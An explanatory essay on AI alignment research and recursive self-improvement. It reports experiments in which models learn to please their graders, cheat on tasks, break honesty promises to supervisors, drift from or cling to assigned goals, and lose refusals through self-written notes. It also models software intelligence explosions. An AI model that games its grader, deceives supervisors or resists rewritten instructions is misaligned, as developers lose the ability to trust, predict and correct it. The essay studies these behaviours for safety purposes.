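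Supervision works best when people keep up with what the system learns. When a discovery creates a new choice, they can tell the system what they think of that choice, so it never has to guess their view from much older guidance. People mostly use AI this way now. Byrnes expects this to end when AI systems can make long series of discoveries alone, because nobody will be able to follow each step. Recent projects such as the Navier–Stokes and Fermat runs fall between these two cases.

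Some people think a system's motives will hold even without close supervision, as long as it works on a narrow technical problem, because it would think creatively about the problem and never about what it really wants. Soares doubts that a system can do the first without the second, because making discoveries requires it to examine and improve its own thinking, which may lead it to re-examine its goals. Byrnes finds neither view convincing without knowing how the system learns.

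Developers can also give a system much clearer goals than Ev could. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that language models learn from court judgments, thousands of philosophy books and countless stories about how people felt, whereas Ev had only a few crude drives. Another argued that goals made of concepts carry over better than goals made of sensations. Ice cream satisfies a desire for sweetness as readily as fruit does, but someone who wants to be healthy can tell the difference. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises than Ev had. Byrnes is only slightly reassured, because the concepts may change as the system learns, and nobody has seen a learned concept remain a fixed goal through changes that large.

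Byrnes also suggests that developers could avoid the problem by trying to give AI systems human-like social and moral feelings, then accepting whatever those systems come to value. Most parents are similarly content to leave the future to the next generation, even though they don't know what it will want. Byrnes doesn't think current training gives AI systems such feelings.

### Learning to please the grader

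Byrnes says today's models can't settle this dispute, because none of them yet learns in the open-ended way he worries about. Researchers can still use them to test whether training teaches the intended goal. In reinforcement learning, an automatic process called a grader scores a model's answers, and those scores determine its reward. The model might learn to do the task well, or to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. If the grader rewards good work, the model's behaviour looks the same in both cases.

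Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model follows its grader or its developers by changing what it believes about each. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than its developers. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model might not believe a strange claim in its instructions, or might recognise it as a test.

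They applied this to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, and it can finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
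| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise differed by a factor of about two between the early copies and nearly 70 between the late ones. The late snapshot's honesty had come to depend on what it thought the grader wanted. When it thought the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early snapshot did, so it hadn't simply become more dishonest. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots also sided more with the grader on trivial points of style, such as single or double quotation marks, while their choices between other authorities changed much less.

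A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader would be hard to predict when it runs alone. It would have no grader to satisfy, and developers can infer little from its good behaviour in training about what it would do instead. More training may not help, because a model that always correctly predicts what the grader wants already gets the highest score, so training has no errors to correct.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published snapshots from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. It may have had too little of this training for the effect to appear, or something about o3's training may have encouraged the effect. Teaching a model to cheat does seem to encourage it. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's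 open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, and found an average shift towards the grader's preference of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

### How traits spread without a reward

Nobody rewarded o3 for thinking about its grader. A trait can spread anyway if it tends to occur in the attempts that succeed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to this problem. In its simplest form it is:

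change in a trait's average level = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is how much of the trait an attempt contains, w is how strongly selection favours that attempt, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20 of every 100 attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. If training keeps only the successes, it keeps 12 attempts with this reasoning and 40 without, so the share with it rises from 20% to about 23%. After ten such rounds with the same success rates, the share would be about 61%.

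Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and the experimenters added a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

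In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general way to measure these pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to identify which parts of training make a trait more common, so that developers could change the cause instead of punishing the trait after it appears. Its measurements may also replace some of the verbal arguments about what training should produce.

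A simpler mathematical model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Training reinforces a trick that works in one kind of task only when that task comes up, but it can reinforce working out what the grader wants in every kind of task. With 1,000 kinds of task and ten successes in each, the trick can be reinforced ten times and the general strategy up to 10,000 times. In the model, even a strategy that is very rare at the start can become dominant if the training is varied enough. Developers usually add variety so that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, but doing so may also favour reward-seeking.

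It is hard to predict how far a bad lesson will spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, recommending theft and violence as ways to make money. Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, found this hopeful because a few good lessons might spread just as widely. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It helped only when the prompt stated that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

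The second result fits what Højmark and colleagues found, because the model seems to have learned a separate way of behaving when it is graded. This is good news for ordinary use, but a long task with automatic checks, like the Fermat runs, closely resembles a graded one.

Released models cheat less than these experimental ones. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. Over a long run, even low rates make cheating likely. If each opportunity to cheat is independent, an agent that meets 100 of them has a 55% chance of cheating at least once at Astra's rate, and a 98% chance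 at Claude's.

### Goals over a long task

An agent with frozen weights can also lose track of a goal it was given in words. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter the agent received money to invest, along with news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, none of which contained an instruction to switch.

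The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent with one that faced no such pressure:

drift = share invested according to the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. With plain instructions, final drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents whose goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those whose goal was low emissions. Adding two sentences that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly for every model.

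In a harder test, the agent had instructions to pursue profit for a while as a means to lower emissions later, and then to return to lowering emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking and more than 90,000 tokens before the switch. Agents were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones.

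Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with one meaningless word repeated to the same length, so distance from the original instructions was apparently not the main cause. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, drift grew with the number of replies. Agents seem to copy what they have done before, even when they should do something else, but this explanation is only a plausible guess because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

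Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test over 30 quarters, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund badly for 30 quarters and had each newer model take over for ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reasoned before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the full set of handover tests. Some of the others named the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the shares they had inherited.

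Some projects already switch models partway through, as OpenAI did in its Navier–Stokes work. A proof checker catches mathematical mistakes that the new model inherits, but it will also accept a correct proof of a statement nobody wanted proved.

Sticking to a goal isn't always good, either. Menon and colleagues also had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote their instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. An agent like that would be hard to correct if its original goal turned out to be a mistake.

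All these tests are short by current standards. The Navier–Stokes agents produced an average of about 13 million tokens each, more than 100 times the length of the longest runs in Arike and colleagues' experiment. The goals in the tests also came from instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how well goals from training last. The results do suggest that on a long task, the record of an agent's own work becomes a large part of its context, and a few early mistakes in that record can influence much of what the agent does later.

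### Agents that change themselves

Change during later learning is the cause that matters most for the systems Byrnes has in mind. It is also the easiest to miss, because developers may have tested the original system thoroughly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that alter their own weights, memory, tools or procedures.

The experiment on weights used Absolute Zero, in which a model sets and solves its own programming exercises. Two models trained this way for 200 steps were tested every ten steps on harmful requests. Their share of safe responses declined gradually, though none of the exercises concerned safety. One of the two was a base model, which had not been through the usual post-training and so had little trained caution to lose. A separate agent that learned to operate a computer gives clearer evidence. It refused harmful instructions and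 avoided fake websites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards.

Agents built on leading models also wrote and reused tools with possible security holes in over 76% of cases. When they looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones about 93% of the time. These are mistakes of judgement more than changes of goal, but a bad tool stays in the agent's collection and affects its later work.

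Memory had the largest measured effect. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes were about fixing software and presumably made the agent more inclined to treat every request as a problem to solve.

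An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong measure of success from its notes. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback on them. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often copied whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the people they were serving. A customer-service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent that had learned that reassurance earned good feedback told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply.

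The coding agent's weights never changed, so its training to refuse was still intact, and removing the notes should bring the refusals back. Developers can read an agent's notes and delete the bad ones, but they have no comparably easy way to find and undo an unwanted change in the weights. Learning that changes the weights is therefore riskier for a system that runs on its own for long periods.

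## AI systems that improve their own training

A model that writes training code, runs experiments or produces training data can affect every model that comes after it, whereas an agent that fills its notes with bad advice mostly harms its own later work. AI companies handed much more of this training work to models in 2026. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*.

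Luna was still trained by outer optimisation, but an AI system made decisions about the training that engineers used to make. The benefit goes to the next model, in this case Luna, rather than to Sol. That model may then be better at training the one after it. AI companies use the term recursive self-improvement for the point at which AI systems can design and train their successors without human help. People still supervise much of the process.

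Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which the company asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, with computing that cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

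### A model of the feedback loop

Much of the debate about takeoff concerns what would happen if AI did all the research on AI while the stock of chips stayed the same. Progress would then depend on better software alone. If progress kept getting faster, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

A small model gives the condition for this. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be all the research effort so far. The model has two rules:

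A = Rʳ

growth of R per month ∝ A

Under the first rule, software efficiency doubles r times whenever total research doubles. The second rule applies because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

For efficiency to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. So:

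time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, while progress continues but slows down if r is below 1. The last column of the table gives the total time for ten doublings if the first takes three months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
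|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 4,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 13 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | About 8 months |

Nobody can measure r directly, because AI has never done all of the research. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued, based on past progress in AI algorithms, that r could well be above 1. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

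The historical data also come from a period when researchers had more chips almost every year. If those extra chips produced some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research effort, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

The model makes several other strong assumptions. It keeps r constant, although the easiest improvements may run out. It also has no upper limit on efficiency, so with r at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes three months, efficiency would become infinite after about 27 months. Any real explosion would have to level off before then. In the model, 1,000 AI researchers are 1,000 times as productive as one, even though many of them might try the same idea. The model also leaves out human work, waiting for experiments and training time.

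### While people still do part of the work

Until AI can do everything, the parts of research that it hasn't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI speeds up half of the work tenfold, the whole process runs only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the process would run only twice as fast.

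Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code. Claude now also reads every proposed change first. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

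Amdahl's law also suggests that steady automation could have a sudden effect. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, raising that share from 50% to 60% increases the overall speed-up from 2x to 2.5x, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from 10x to 100x. A company could therefore automate research at an even pace for years, see modest benefits, and then speed up enormously as the last human tasks are automated. This would happen only if AI can do those last tasks quickly, and some, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, may take just as long for an AI as for a human.

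### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers may leave each of them with half as many experiments. One way to include this in the model is to let research effort grow as Aᵃ instead of A, where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of extra chips. The length of each doubling compared with the last then becomes

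2^(1/r − a)

and progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. With r at 1.2, a has to be above 0.83. If a is 0.5, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last, and ten doublings take nearly nine years instead of 19 months.

But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run both AI researchers and experiments. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, the numbers of researchers and experiments grow together, and the original model applies again.

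Whether more efficient software lets a company run more experiments depends on what researchers need to test. Training a model of a fixed size takes less computing power every year. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, as the Claude agents' method for supervising stronger models did. If researchers can trust only experiments close in size to the latest models, each experiment will use about the same share of the company's chips however efficient the software becomes.

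In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's staff. The answer about computing power implies that a typical researcher would rather lose the agents than half of the chips. This rough evidence fits a value of *a* well below 1, although the questions were hypothetical and people may value future agents more.

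Running the agents also takes chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. A Google DeepMind manager responsible for self-improvement has said that the loop speeds up when a team that trains models asks for time on Gemini 4 Argon, the company's flagship model, instead of raw chips. A team would ask for this only if it expected Argon's work to be worth more than the experiments those chips could have run.

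Data could become scarce too. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this would slow an explosion but not stop it. Forethought points out that much software progress consists of getting the same ability from less data, so the explosion doesn't need an ever-larger supply. It does need better data, which developers currently get from people, for example by paying experts to record how they solve problems. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. Reinforcement learning already produces such examples in some subjects, as it did when AlphaZero played itself. In subjects without exact checks, the AI would again need a reliable way to judge its own ideas.

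### New models take months to train

Ideas for better training have no effect on an AI workforce until someone uses them to train a new AI system. If every training run took 100 days, a company could complete only three or four generations a year in sequence, however fast its AI researchers worked. The model's doubling times could not stay below 100 days for long.

Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. A company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training and the rest to make the model more capable. If the first run takes 100 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before, any number of runs will take less than 200 days in total. Retraining would then delay an explosion but not prevent it.

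The size of the delay depends mostly on how long training takes when the explosion starts. Davidson's theoretical analysis has training runs getting shorter well beforehand, so retraining costs little time by then. In the note's spreadsheet model, which starts with longer runs, the delay is larger:

| First training run | Effect of retraining on the length of the explosion | Total length, except with very extreme assumptions |
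|---|---|---|
| 100 days | About three times as long | More than 10 months |
| 30 days | About twice as long | More than 7 months |

These figures make a takeoff of days or weeks unlikely by this route, but an explosion lasting ten months would still be very fast by most standards. Developers could reduce the delay by training further from existing weights, or by finding a form of continual learning that doesn't make models forget. An explosion held up by retraining would look uneven from outside, because AI researchers could accumulate many improvements during a training run, and all of them would take effect when the new model started work.

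### What the companies have measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a company's speed-up. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that this did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

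Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That may be right, but without the evidence, outsiders can't judge METR's finding that no significant bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

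Employees' own estimates are much higher than the measured speed-up. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. By the time of METR's study, users of the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. If that figure were right and AI helped with only about half of the work that determines the pace of progress, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.9. The comparison is loose, because employees imagined having no AI at all, whereas METR compared progress with a period when employees already had some. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, if experiments and human decisions were holding research back, one would expect a large gap between personal productivity and overall progress.

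Training time has not been an obvious obstacle at Anthropic, which finished training three unreleased models between July and October, about one every month or two. These models also make it much harder to argue that ability rose in a single step with no lasting change in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could make that argument.

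By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of code changes. People also remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

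Google's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. The new rate is 30% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data fit a real 30% speed-up about as well as they fit none, so the report is better evidence against a large acceleration than against a small one. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

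The share of code changes that Google's staff handed over completely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It would reach 50% in about three and a half years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or in about 16 months if it kept growing by the same proportion. Five months of data is too little to tell which pattern the growth follows.

In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was much more positive. He attributed the company's faster releases and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, though he said human oversight would remain essential (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). He gave no figures. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he also credited investments and bets from six or seven months earlier, and insisted that there had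 been no sudden change.

His statement doesn't have to contradict the October report. AI can contribute usefully to every new model while the rate of progress barely changes, especially if rival companies' models improve for the same reason. Google also released several models after Argon, and its use of agents was growing. But an executive's general remark about a product is much weaker evidence than a measured trend, even an uncertain one.

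OpenAI estimates that, from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate on individual research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents were better at the longer tasks in October than they had been at the shorter ones in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

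In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such data should replace the usual extrapolations, because benchmarks favour neat tasks that software can score, while real research is much messier. OpenAI's agents succeed on slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, whereas METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of about twelve hours for a model from early 2026. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts had implied. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less of this kind. This is a serious gap, because METR found the largest acceleration at Anthropic.

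### Choosing which experiments to run

Research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and experiments, matters more when chips are scarce. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach the same result gains as much as one who gets twice the computing power. If AI developed much better research taste than people, that would raise *a* in the model.

So far, models seem worse than experienced researchers at judging whether a project is worth starting. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* estimates that people agree with the researchers' preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test doesn't establish which proposals would have led to better research, so part of the gap might come from human fashions that a model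 doesn't share. But researchers usually have no better standard when they decide what to fund.

Anthropic found 129 moments in the middle of projects when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the suggestions. In April 2026 the best model beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. So the models' advice would have helped most if someone had known in advance when the researcher was about to make a mistake.

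The models' advantage is clearest where a result can be measured within hours or days. An extreme example is Anthropic's standard test, in which a model tries to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from many improvements of this kind, and that new ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. If so, mediocre judgement about large questions would not prevent models from accelerating AI progress for a long time, though it might limit how far the acceleration went.

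### The cases for a fast and a gradual transition

Many people at the leading companies expect full recursive self-improvement soon. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in 2026 that it would begin within three to twelve months unless governments slowed it down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of it happening by 2028 at 60%. In August, Anthropic said that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's findings implies that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away.

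Company staff have reasons to exaggerate how much AI speeds up research, but independent forecasters have recently underestimated it. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. A deliberate slowdown could still make all these dates too early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

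Most of these forecasts are about when AI will be able to do all of the research, not how fast progress would be afterwards. That speed depends on r and on how much can be achieved by adding AI researchers without adding chips.

The case for a fast transition assumes that r is slightly above 1. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, better research taste makes each one more informative, and training runs become shorter. These changes keep a close to 1, so a × r stays above 1 and each doubling is quicker than the last. Progress at Anthropic has already sped up while people still make the most important decisions, and removing the last human steps would have a much larger effect than removing the first ones. The stock of chips is also growing, which would add to any gains from the software loop. Google's parent company alone plans to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly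 on AI infrastructure.

In the gradual case, a is much lower. Researchers need large experiments to learn what works in large models, and the share of the company's chips that those experiments use doesn't shrink. At the one company where anyone has measured it, a workforce that considers itself 12 times as productive has so far produced roughly twice the progress. As AI takes over the easier tasks, more of the remaining process is waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. Progress can then be much faster than in 2024 and still depend on how quickly people build chips and power stations. Pope's reason for expecting a less abrupt change than the human one also applies here, since AI research isn't wasting a huge amount of learning that it could suddenly start to keep.

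The two cases therefore differ mainly in a × r, the return on better software when the number of chips stays the same. If r is 1.2, ten doublings would take 19 months with a = 1 and nearly nine years with a = 0.5. Even in the fast case, the change could start gradually. If the first doubling took three months, the next four would take about 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9 months. A company that tracked efficiency closely could notice this pattern within the first year.

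Companies could estimate a before then. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose by 62% between September and October, while some teams presumably had about the same chips for experiments in both months. If those teams' research results rose by nearly the same proportion as their use of agents, a would be close to 1. If results hardly changed, then chips or human decisions were limiting progress. The companies already collect most of the data needed for this comparison, but Anthropic's redactions suggest they may be reluctant to publish it.
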